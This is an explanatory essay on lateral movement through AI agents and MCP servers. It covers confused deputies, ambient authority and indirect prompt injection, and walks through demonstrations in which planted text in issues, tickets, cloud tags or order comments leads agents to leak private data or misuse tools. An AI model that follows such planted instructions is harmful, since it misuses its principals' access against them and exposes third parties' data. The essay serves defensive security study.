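# Lateral movement through AI agents, MCP servers, APIs and databases

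## Lateral movement, isolation and how agents connect to systems

Lateral movement is the part of a cyberattack in which an intruder moves from one compromised system in an organisation to others. Security teams try to prevent it by isolating systems from each other. For example, they might block connections from the public web server to the payroll database and give the account that publishes the website no login for payroll.

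An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools to complete a task. To be useful, it often holds connections to several systems at once, such as a mailbox, a code repository and a customer database. In agent-mediated lateral movement, an attacker uses the agent's own authorised connections to pass commands or data between systems that had no direct route to each other.

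### Moving over the network and moving with a stolen identity

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines lateral movement as the techniques that adversaries use to "enter and control remote systems on a network". The machine an intruder breaks into first is often not the one they want, so they explore the network to find their target and work towards it through several machines and accounts.

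Some intruders move between systems by attacking software over the network. For example, an intruder who controls an office laptop might exploit an unpatched bug in a file server to run their own code on it. This works only if the laptop can send traffic to the server, so a firewall that blocks that traffic prevents the attack.

Other intruders move by logging in as somebody else. Windows stores passwords as hashes, scrambled forms of the originals, and some Windows login methods accept the hash in place of the password. An intruder who copies an administrator's hash from the laptop can therefore log in to other machines as that administrator without learning the password. This technique, called "passing the hash", doesn't require a flaw in the destination's software. MITRE notes that legitimate credentials, used with the operating system's own tools, may be harder to spot than remote-control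 software that the intruder installs.

The same thing happens with online services, which accept requests from other programs through an application programming interface (API). A program usually proves what it is allowed to do by presenting a credential called an access token, and anyone who steals the token can make the same requests. Agents rely heavily on these tokens to connect to online services.

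### What makes a resource isolated

An isolated resource is a system that its owners meant to make unreachable to outsiders or less trusted systems. Organisations isolate systems in several ways and usually combine them.

The simplest way to isolate a database is to have no network route to it from the internet. The database has only a private address, and a firewall drops all traffic to it except from one application server, so an attacker on the internet cannot connect to try a password.

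Separate accounts can protect two systems even when they share a network. If each system accepts only its own logins, a password stolen from one won't work on the other. This protection disappears if a single account has rights on both.

Many cloud services give each customer a tenant, which is a walled-off part of the shared service. Two companies that use the same online ticketing product may have their records on the same physical disks, but the provider's software keeps each company's staff out of the other's records. Large organisations also open several tenants, for example to keep test systems separate from live ones.

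The theory behind these arrangements dates back to at least 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described complete isolation as a separation into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". They treated it only as a starting point. People who share nothing might as well each have a private computer, and most useful systems require some sharing, so the practical problem is how to control that sharing.

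Their best-known answer is the principle of least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that interact, so there are fewer to audit when somebody suspects misuse.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a potential path for information between those users. An agent connected to many systems is a shared mechanism. Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. Developers can list the privileges a payroll program needs because it has one job, but a general assistant's job changes with every request, so it needs many privileges to cover everything a user might ask for.

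### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or query a database. An agent consists of the model and a program around it, and that program runs the loop:

1. The program sends the model the task and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a specification of the inputs it accepts.
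2. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call one of the tools with particular inputs.
3. If the model requested a tool, the program makes the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
4. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

A model's context is the text it receives at each turn, including the results of earlier tool calls. The model uses this context to choose which tools the agent calls and in what order. No developer specifies the sequence in advance, so something the agent reads from one system can determine what it does next in another.

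Developers at first wrote a custom connector for each service they wanted a model to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard that lets agents reach external tools and data through one common interface. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic gave as its reason that even the most sophisticated models were "constrained by their isolation from data", behind information silos and legacy systems. A connector can bridge the silos that old software created by accident, but also those that somebody built on purpose.

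The protocol has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the MCP software development kits at more than 400 million a month in July 2026. By November, there were more than 700 million downloads in 30 days, up from about 90 million a year earlier, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* by the protocol's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are closer to actual use, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level.

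MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent, often by connecting to an API or a database. The host keeps one MCP client for each connected server, and each client communicates only with its own server.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The ticketing server receives the calls addressed to it, and receives data from the mailbox server only if the host passes it on. The host keeps the full conversation and combines the context from all its clients. According to the MCP documentation, the protocol does not dictate how an application uses its model or manages that context, so the host determines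 what may pass between servers.

### One tool call from request to answer

Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant which customers' contracts end this month, and her company runs a remote MCP server in front of its customer database. The request passes through several systems, and the credential changes along the way.

1. **User to host.** The manager types her question. She has signed in to the host application, and that login gives her no direct rights in the database.
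2. **Host to model.** The host combines her question with the conversation so far and the tool descriptions, and sends all of it to the model. The host has its own credential for the model provider. In a well-built system the context contains no database password.
3. **Model to host.** The model returns the name of a tool and the inputs for it, here a range of dates. It holds no credential.
4. **MCP client to MCP server.** The host passes the call to the client for that server, and the client attaches an access token. Model Context Protocol (2026) bases this step on OAuth, a common standard by which a user grants a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues the token for use at the MCP server.
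5. **MCP server to database.** The server checks the token and turns the call into a database query. For the query it needs a second credential, which it holds itself. It may not simply forward the client's token, a practice that the specification forbids, as the API company Zuplo explains in its glossary.
6. **Database to MCP server.** The database checks the server's credential, runs the query and returns the matching rows.
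7. **MCP server to user.** The rows travel back through the client to the host, which adds them to the context. The model writes an answer from them. The rows are now plain text, and the database's access rules no longer apply to them.

The credential in step 5 determines whose permissions apply to a call. Speakeasy's *Upstream credentials*, documentation from a company that sells tools for building MCP servers, describes two options. The system can store a token for each user, so that a call runs with that user's rights in the service behind the server, or the server can use one key for every caller. With a shared key, the database applies the same permissions to the sales manager and to an intern, and it logs both people's requests under the server's account. Only checks in the MCP server can then give the two people different access.

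The model in this example never handles a secret, but its output determines how the client and the server use theirs. The credential checks establish whether the caller may make such a request, but not who originated it. This allows for a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone who lacks them can misuse.

### Local servers, remote servers and plain APIs

The sales manager's company ran its server remotely, on a different machine from the host. Remote servers communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and typically serve many clients. If such a server holds a shared database key, it uses that key for all of them.

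A local server runs on the same machine as the host and typically serves one client. The server and client exchange text through the operating system's standard input and output, so step 4 changes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) says a local server should take its credentials from its environment instead of using the OAuth procedure. In practice, these credentials are settings, often API keys, that the server process receives when it starts. Unless somebody confines it, the process runs with the user's rights and can open any file that the user can.

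In July 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of "MCP tunnels", which connect its Claude models to MCP servers inside a company's private network. The company does not need to give the server a public address or add a firewall rule that admits incoming traffic. A scan from outside would therefore show no new opening, even though an agent outside the network can now reach a server inside it.

None of this is specific to MCP. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions custom API connectors and agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen as earlier ways to give models access to outside systems. There too, a program around the model holds the API key, the model chooses the call, and the result goes back into the context. MCP mainly makes it easier to add connections, including through software written by strangers. Zhao and colleagues put the number of publicly available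 MCP servers at more than 16,000 by August 2025, the vast majority written by independent developers.

### Indirect prompt injection

Tool results enter the same context as the user's request, so attackers can use them for prompt injection, which means crafting input to make a model depart from its instructions. According to *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025), prompt injection works by confusing the model about the boundaries of its instructions.

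In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent later reads and follows, such as an email, a web page, a support ticket or a database field. The attacker may have no account on the agent or any system behind it. They only need to be able to write somewhere the agent will read, and a public contact form may be enough.

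Conventional software has a dependable defence against a similar problem. A program can send a database the query and the customer's name separately, and the database will treat the name as a value whatever characters it contains. Language models have no equivalent. A model computes its output from a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) that includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results.

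Hosts label the parts of the model's input, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than text from a tool. However, the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing enforces the preference that the model learned in training. Better training can lower the share of injections that succeed, but it cannot guarantee that a newly worded one will fail.

Developers also cannot solve the problem by having models ignore every instruction that arrives in data, because users want agents to follow some of them. People ask agents to work through the to-do list in a document, for example, or to fix a bug by following the steps in a ticket. The agent has to judge from the text alone which instructions the user wants it to follow.

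This is similar to an older technique in the MITRE catalogue, in which an attacker who can write to a shared drive or an internal code repository adds malicious code to a valid file, and the code runs on the machine of anyone who opens it. With an agent, the planted material can be ordinary prose, which the agent may act on as soon as it reads it. How far the attacker can then move depends on which other systems the agent can reach and what its credentials permit.

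## How an agent's privileges open a path between separated systems

How far an attacker can move through an agent depends on what the agent connects. A graph can show these connections, with a node for each system or group of people and an arrow wherever commands or data may pass from one node to another. An attacker can send commands or data from A to B only if a chain of arrows leads from A to B. If no chain leads either way, A and B are isolated from each other.

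### A support queue, a customer database and an email account

An online shop might let anyone submit a support request through a web form, which puts the request in a queue for support staff to answer. The shop keeps its customers' names, addresses and orders in a separate database, whose firewall admits only the warehouse system. Strangers can write to the queue, but no path leads from them to the database or from the database to them.

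The shop then adds an agent that answers routine requests by reading the queue, looking up orders in the database and sending replies by email. To allow the lookups, the shop gives the agent's MCP server a database login and adds that server to the firewall's list. The database still has no route from the internet, but the graph now has arrows from the queue to the agent, between the agent and the database in both directions, and from the agent to any email address.

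| From | To | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Support queue | Web form | Web form |
| Strangers | Customer database | No path | Queue → agent → database query |
| Customer database | Strangers | No path | Query result → agent → email |

A stranger can use a support request to instruct the agent to look up someone else's order and email out the result. If the agent complies, it uses its own database login and email account, so the stranger doesn't need a connection to the database or a password for it.

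In the graph, every node passes on whatever it receives, which overstates some risks. The agent might ignore the planted instructions, or the email tool might accept only the address on the customer's account. The example also leaves out paths through people. In many shops, support staff can already read both systems and send email, and fraudsters sometimes talk them into giving out customers' details. But staff may notice an odd request, and a fraudster has to persuade them one at a time. An agent applies the same model to every ticket, so wording that works once will probably work again.

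*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends keeping two graphs: an authority graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a content graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. The authority graph shows no problem with the shop's agent, because the shop granted each privilege on purpose. The path from strangers to the database appears only in the content graph. The support queue belongs in both graphs, because the agent needs permission to read it and it is a source of untrusted text.

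### Counting the new paths

An agent that can read from and write to each of k systems can move data from any one of them to any of the other k − 1, which makes k(k − 1) ordered pairs of source and destination. The order matters because copying payroll data to a public website is different from copying website text into payroll. With 8 systems, there are 8 × 7 = 56 pairs.

Before agents, a company that wanted all 56 flows would have needed as many as 56 one-way connectors, and someone could have reviewed each one. An agent needs only 8 connections. Adding a ninth creates 16 more flows, 8 into the new system and 8 out of it, but the person who approves it sees a request for one connection.

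Most agents cannot write to every system. If an agent can read r systems and write to w systems, and b systems are on both lists, the number of pairs is rw − b. An agent that reads 8 systems and can write to only one of them creates 7 pairs, so removing write access quickly reduces the total. The shop's agent reads two systems and writes only to email, which makes two pairs. Emailing text from the queue is mostly harmless, but emailing customer records is not. The formula counts only deliveries of data, not the database queries that a planted instruction can trigger, so it understates how much control a stranger gains.

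The number of pairs is also an upper limit on how many matter. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with eight MCP servers, which form 56 ordered pairs. One server only tells the time, and excluding the 14 pairs that start or end there leaves 42. However, a tool that looks read-only may be able to write. For example, if an agent can fetch any web page, the address it requests can carry data to whoever runs the site.

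### Norm Hardy's compiler

The shop's agent is a confused deputy, and this kind of failure is much older than language models. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its users a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the user named. The compiler also recorded statistics about which language features people used in a file called STAT, in its own directory, SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

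Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for files in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found it hard to say what was at fault, because the code that wrote the debugging output did its job correctly. He considered having the compiler check file names first, but no rule worked. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to SYSX. Banning the name BILL would protect only that file, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. He thought the code became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To foresee this, somebody would have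 had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the authority of whoever ran it, as well as the licence from Tymshare, and it could not specify to the operating system which of the two it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also needed authority to use things other than files.

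Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to BILL would have no BILL capability to hand over, so the trick would fail without anybody checking file names.

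An agent also has two masters, which *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies as the person who installed the agent and whichever document or tool description it retrieved last. The problem is harder to fix in agents than in the compiler, which had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so its programmers could have attached the right capability to each. A model produces a tool call from everything in its context at once, and nobody can reliably tell from the call which text led to it.

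In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes language models as "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

### Ambient authority

The compiler's licence was an example of ambient authority, which means privileges that apply to every request a program makes, whoever prompted it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if the person in front of it qualifies. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests a file by name, and the account it runs under determines whether the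 request succeeds. The program does not specify which of its rights it is using, or on whose behalf.

An agent's MCP client usually attaches the same access token whether a call came from an employee's question or from a sentence in a support ticket. Using a separate token for each server limits what each call can do, but the authority is still ambient because the choice of tool determines the token and the call does not record who requested it.

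Surapani and colleagues write that under a strict capability design the confused deputy "cannot arise", although they found no agent framework that enforces such a design from end to end. Miller and colleagues, however, argue that a program with separate capabilities can still become confused, for example if it tries each one in turn until a request succeeds. To be safe, the program must keep track of what each capability is for.

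The caution seems right for agents, because an agent can legitimately hold one capability for the whole customer database and another for email, and a planted sentence can still lead it to use one after the other. Capabilities would help more if the agent received new ones for each task. An agent answering one customer's ticket could then hold a reference to that customer's record but not to any other customer's.

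### Isolation without a network route

Many access rules rest on assumptions that held well enough before agents. Six of them fail once an agent connects the systems.

Treating a system as isolated if no network route leads to it was a good, though imperfect, approximation when attackers had to send traffic to a system to attack it. Most databases have an application in front of them that an attacker might misuse, but developers usually wrote the application's queries in advance, which limited what it could request. An agent composes its requests as it goes and can send anything that its tools and login allow.

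In the shop, a stranger's instruction causes the agent's own server, which is on the firewall's list, to query the database. The security consultant Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, calls this a trust bridge. It consists of a source that anyone can write to, an agent, and a sensitive system that was not designed to take instructions from that source.

### Authenticated callers and their intentions

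A valid credential shows who is calling, but services also treat it as evidence that the caller intends the request. This is usually right for conventional programs, because they do what their developer wrote or what their user clicked. Hardy's compiler was one exception, and Miller and colleagues noted in 2003 that such confused deputies were a common source of security incidents, including on the web.

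In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, replacing the email address on a customer's account with the attacker's and starting a password reset. The credentials are all valid, narrow and short-lived, and the record of who delegated what is in order, but the user requested neither change. Kale argues that identity checks establish only who is making a request.

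*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three common software packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can use. But unless a developer adds the check, none of them compares the values in a call, such as the amount and destination of a refund, against a policy before running the tool.

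In a test with a mock merchant, LangChain's default code made an unauthorised change to the payout account. A check against a fixed list of approved accounts, kept where the model could not alter it, blocked the same call. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a benchmark of 27 models, in which attackers presented the unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

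### A user's full rights

Operating systems commonly run a program with all the rights of the user who starts it. This was tolerable because the user directed the program, and because most people use only a small part of their access on a given day. An agent can use any of that access within seconds, in response to text the user has never read.

The task usually requires far less access than the agent has. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user who writes "triage these tickets" states a goal without specifying which records the agent may open or whom it may write to. The scopes on an access token do not specify these limits either. For example, a scope that permits reading files does not identify which files the task needs, who may receive their contents or when the task ends.

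In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays.

Running an agent with the user's rights does solve a different problem, the confused deputy attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this as an agent accessing a resource for a user when the agent has permission and the user does not. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has administrative access to the HR database. If the agent had only the employee's rights, the database would reject the request.

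This definition leaves out cases where the user has permission and someone else exploits it through text the agent reads. For example, an HR manager's agent with exactly the manager's rights can read every salary, and instructions in a job applicant's CV can make it do so.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The shop's agent would then lose its general access to the customer database as soon as it opened a stranger's ticket. It could still look up an order for a customer who had logged in before writing, because that customer is allowed to see the order.

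### Stored data

Text in a database field can trigger actions without a person reading it and deciding to act, though reviewers tend to assume it can't. In SQL injection, an older example, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. David C notes that such attacks are now rare on websites, but the remedy, keeping commands and values apart, has no equivalent in a language model.

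Someone with permission to edit a harmless-looking field may be able to give commands to any agent that reads it. Orca Security, a cloud security company, describes an intruder who breaks into one part of a company's cloud but fails to move over the network. The intruder's only useful permission is to edit labels on other machines, so the intruder writes instructions into a label and hopes that the security team's AI assistant will read it.

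An ordinary access review might rate that permission as trivial. If the company shuts the intruder out but leaves the label in place, an agent may still read its text months later.

### Connections approved separately

Organisations often approve connections one at a time, assuming that two safe connections remain safe together. This approach worked best when the program between the two connections did one fixed job, but its flaw is an old one. The *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline*, American guidance for networks that carry classified information, calls it the cascading problem.

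In the guideline's example, system A handles Top Secret and Secret data, and system B handles Secret and Confidential data. Officials have approved each system as secure enough to keep its own two levels apart. A link between them carries only Secret data, which both may handle, so the link follows the rules as well. However, an attacker could do the following:

1. Use malicious software in A to pass Top Secret data off as Secret.
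2. Send the data over the link to B.
3. Use malicious software in B to pass the same data off as Confidential.

The network now spans three levels, although its parts were only strong enough to handle two. The administrators of A and B cannot discover this by checking their own connections, because the problem is visible only when looking at the whole network.

The guideline's quick test rules out a cascading problem if, for every pair of systems, the two ranges of levels do not overlap or one lies entirely within the other. A and B fail the test because both handle Secret but each also handles a level that the other does not. Failing does not prove that there is a problem, because the test ignores which systems are connected.

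An agent makes the attacker's job easier. In the guideline's example, the attacker has to defeat two systems, but a single planted instruction may lead an agent through every step. At the shop, one manager might approve the agent's connection to the queue and another its connection to email. Both decisions could be sensible, and neither manager would have had to consider the path between the queue and email.

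*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) defines context isolation, the property that such approvals implicitly rely on. It means that what an agent learns from one server must not influence its calls to another unless a policy explicitly permits it. A host that puts every server's results into one context lacks this property. Acharya and Gupta propose a design that would enforce it but have not built it. They describe proving that a combination of secure tools is itself secure as an open problem.

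Combining data from connected systems can also reveal information that none of them held. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that no single source disclosed. Permissions on individual tools cannot prevent this, because each tool returns only data the assistant is allowed to see.

### Read access

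Administrators often grant read-only access more freely than write access, because a reader cannot change or delete anything. Miller and colleagues describe a more cautious pair of rules, traditional in classified systems, under which a program may read only data at or below its clearance and write only to places at or above it. The limit on writing is meant to stop a program that has read a secret from copying it somewhere less protected. Most business software sets the two permissions independently and relies on readers not to disclose what they read.

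An agent's discretion is less dependable, because whatever it reads enters its context and a later tool call can carry it elsewhere. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves a project from one directory to another. It copies the configuration files as asked, including the API keys in them, which puts working credentials outside the boundary that protected them. No attacker is involved, and neither the reading nor the writing is harmful by itself.

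An agent can also pick up planted instructions from what it reads. Even if the shop gives its agent read-only access to the support queue, anyone who can write to the queue could still influence what the agent does with the database and the email account.

### A third kind of lateral movement?

Security specialists disagree about whether lateral movement through agents is new. Orca Security calls it "AI-induced lateral movement" and presents AI as a third dimension after network and identity. Schneider calls it agent-mediated lateral movement and also counts it as a third class. He anticipates the objection that it is ordinary identity abuse because the agent has credentials. He replies that in identity-based movement the attacker obtains a token or password and uses it, whereas an attacker who goes through an agent never touches the credential but manipulates the program that holds it.

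Others instead consider these familiar failures of access control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization* describes every agent security problem as "an identity and authorization problem wearing a different mask". An author at the security training organisation SANS likewise thinks only the scale of the problem is new.

The security firm Quarkslab built a demonstration medical chatbot with a tool that returned the records of any patient whose number it received, so a logged-in patient could ask for somebody else's records. Telling the model to disclose only the current patient's records blocked the direct request but not an instruction hidden in a file. Quarkslab then changed the tool to check that the requested number belonged to the logged-in user. After that, the hidden instruction failed even with the original, weaker prompt. Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy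 is an authorisation problem, not an AI problem.

In the demonstration, a check on the logged-in patient's rights was enough because the attacker wanted records that the patient had no right to see. The same check would not protect the patient's own records. If a hidden instruction told the agent to send them to a stranger, the number would match and the tool would return them.

An attacker who never touches the credential is typical of confused deputies in general, so passing Schneider's test for novelty does not show that an attack is new. Hardy's user, for example, never held the compiler's licence. Some cases also do not fit the usual meaning of lateral movement, which MITRE defines as entering and controlling remote systems. A stranger who receives a customer's address by email does not gain control of any system.

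Real attacks can also cross categories. Schneider's main case is an attack that a researcher demonstrated against the coding assistant Cline. Instructions in the title of a public issue led to the theft of a token used to publish software, and an attacker with that token could then continue by conventional identity abuse. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) avoids the question of categories by treating lateral movement as the sixth of seven stages in an attack that begins with prompt injection.

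The stronger case for novelty is that an agent can do a lot and others can easily direct it. Schneider lists broad access to tools, freedom to act without approval at each boundary, and instructions that arrive in the same channel as data. Tymshare's compiler, by contrast, had one extra licence, and the user could influence how it used that licence only by supplying a file name.

Defenders who classify these attacks as identity abuse will narrow each agent's credentials, check the user's rights on every request and look for stolen tokens. These measures would have caught the flaw in Quarkslab's chatbot. But SC Media's *The next insider threat doesn't have a pulse* notes that "a perfectly credentialed agent can still behave badly". The usual signs of a stolen credential, such as failed logins or a token used on an unfamiliar machine, do not appear when an agent uses its own token from its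 usual server. Replacing the token after an incident may not help either, because the agent receives the new one and can read the planted text again.

Defenders who believe there is a third kind of lateral movement will also examine what each agent reads. Schneider advises them to find every agent that reads from an untrusted source and writes to a privileged system, and to split its tools so that no single agent does both. He also recommends logging each tool call with the origin of each input, the policy decision, any human approval and the resulting changes. The danger is that an organisation invests in these measures while its tools still lack basic permission checks. Surapani and colleagues propose that software consult both their authority graph and their content graph at every tool call.

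*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives formal support for both limiting an agent's authority and checking the data it sends. It shows that narrowing an agent's authority as it delegates work can stop several kinds of attack, including some leaks to outside destinations. But it also proves that a monitor that checks permissions and ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see.

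The shop's agent has such a destination, because it must email people to do its job. Suppose its credential lets it reply only to the person who wrote the ticket. If the agent has already read another customer's record, it can still email that record to the stranger, who wrote the ticket. The shop has to prevent the agent from reading the record or check what the email contains.

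## Instructions hidden in data that an agent reads

An attacker who uses planted text to reach a system usually goes through four stages, as the stranger did with the online shop's support queue:

1. Someone with little or no access writes instructions in a field that an agent will later read. They use a right they legitimately have, such as submitting a contact form or commenting on a public software project.
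2. The agent reads the field during normal work, often because an employee has asked for something routine like a summary of new tickets.
3. The agent follows the instructions and calls a tool on a second system. It uses its own credentials, so the second system receives an ordinary authorised request.
4. The agent sends what it found to a place the attacker can read, or it changes something, such as a customer record or a piece of software.

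The attacker acts only in the first stage and can't choose when the later stages happen. Any of them may fail. The agent might never retrieve the field, the model might not follow the instructions, or an employee might refuse to approve the tool call.

Planting text takes little effort, so attackers can try many times. If each ticket with planted text had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 50 tickets would give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores one wording will probably ignore it again, so an attacker would have to vary the text.

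### Entry point, data source and exit

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has access to an entry point the attacker can write to, a data source the attacker cannot read, and an exit where the attacker can collect the result. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The three may belong to one product or even one record. In a demonstration involving the database service Supabase, the instructions arrived in a support ticket and the data left through the same ticket. An administrator who looks only for agents connected to several products would miss this path.

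An attacker who wants to change something needs only an entry point and a target. For example, blocking every way to send data out would not prevent an agent from replacing the email address on a customer's account.

### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration attack whose entry point, data source and exit were all on GitHub and accessed through GitHub's official MCP server.

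The researchers created a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, using Claude 4 Opus, and planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. When they asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one and fetched data from the private repositories. It then put the data in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read the names of the private repositories, the user's earnings and the user's plan to move to South America.

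The data moved from private repositories to a public one. The attacker needed only the right to open an issue, while the agent used the account owner's access. GitHub's permission checks would not block this, since the owner may read the private repositories and write to the public one.

Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls and no longer watch what the agent does.

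The company, which sells tools for securing agents, considers this a flaw in the design of agent systems that GitHub alone cannot fix by patching its server. This seems largely right, because the server receives two permitted requests and cannot detect that text in a stranger's issue led to the second.

A server can still check requests for dangerous content. GitHub (2025) later began scanning inputs to its remote MCP server's tools when they concern public repositories. By default, the server blocks a call that contains an exposed secret, such as a password or API key, though most users can override the block. This could catch a leaked credential, but not private information that doesn't resemble one, such as somebody's salary or plan to move abroad.

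### Several accounts under one agent

In the GitHub demonstration, a single account had access to everything. Agents often hold accounts on unrelated services too, a situation that Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg (2025), in *IdentityMesh*, examined for the company Lasso Security. They use the name "identity mesh" for what happens when one agent combines logins that were meant to stay separate. Their three scenarios follow different paths:

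| Agent | Entry point | Data source | Exit or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support employee's assistant | Public contact form | Notion documents and Slack conversations | New issue in a public GitHub repository |
| Company's custom support agent | Bug report | None needed | Malicious link in a company-wide Slack channel |
| Agent in the Comet browser | GitHub issue | Latest email in Gmail | Public comment on the same issue |

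In the first scenario, an employee called Lea asks her assistant to process the latest tickets. The assistant sends data from the company's internal documents to a public website, using her accounts throughout.

The custom agent in the second scenario needs only its ordinary permission to post in Slack. It does not leak anything itself. The attacker relies on colleagues trusting this internal tool enough to click the link it posts.

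Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. Browsers normally prevent code on one website from reading another site's pages, so a page on GitHub can't read the user's email. Comet's agent can get around this separation because it operates the browser as the user would, and the user is already logged in to both sites.

Lanyado and colleagues write that they exploited the weakness, but they describe the first two cases as stories about unnamed companies and give no success rates. The scenarios are therefore better evidence of what the permissions allow than of how often a model would follow the instructions.

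One of their recommendations is to give each agent a single, narrow identity. They concede this does not always help and cite the first scenario, presumably because Lea's assistant needs several systems to answer a ticket.

### Cloud tags and order comments

Orca Security tested its idea of hiding instructions in tags, the labels on cloud machines. It targeted Prowler, an open-source tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems and includes an AI assistant.

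The researchers installed their own copy of Prowler, gave it read access to machines in a demonstration account, and wrote instructions in a machine's tag. In separate tests, they got the assistant to talk like a pirate, disclose its list of tools, and run one that returned a harmless list of providers.

The instructions passed from a field that a cloud user could edit to an assistant that security staff would use. The assistant misused only one privilege, its ability to run that listing tool. It took no confidential data and changed nothing in the cloud account, so the test did not reach the fourth stage.

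Schneider describes the result as coercing a "remediation agent" into using tools beyond its intended scope. Orca's account supports the narrower conclusion that text in a tag can make the assistant call a tool it already has. Orca argues that the consequences would be worse if an assistant could send email, make payments or change code.

A planted tag might also do harm without a tool call. Orca suggests that the assistant could recommend a malicious web address to the engineer, who would then complete the attack by visiting it.

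Orca's second example is about Open Mercato, an open-source framework for business software, which in January 2026 added an assistant that uses MCP. A customer hides instructions in the comments of an order placed on a public website. An employee later asks the assistant to summarise recent orders, and the comment influences what it does. Orca labels this an "attack hypothesis" and doesn't report any stolen data or altered orders. The path is plausible because the assistant reads text from customers and can use the company's business data, but how far an attacker could get would depend on the assistant's tools and permissions.

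### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant whose command-line version is available from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reports that an unauthorised party used a compromised token to publish version 2.3.0 on 17 February 2026. Installing this version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent.

According to further text from the advisory, reproduced by the security company Miggo, OpenClaw is not malicious and nothing else in the release changed except the installation settings. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the company's monitoring detected the suspicious release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. People and automated systems still downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

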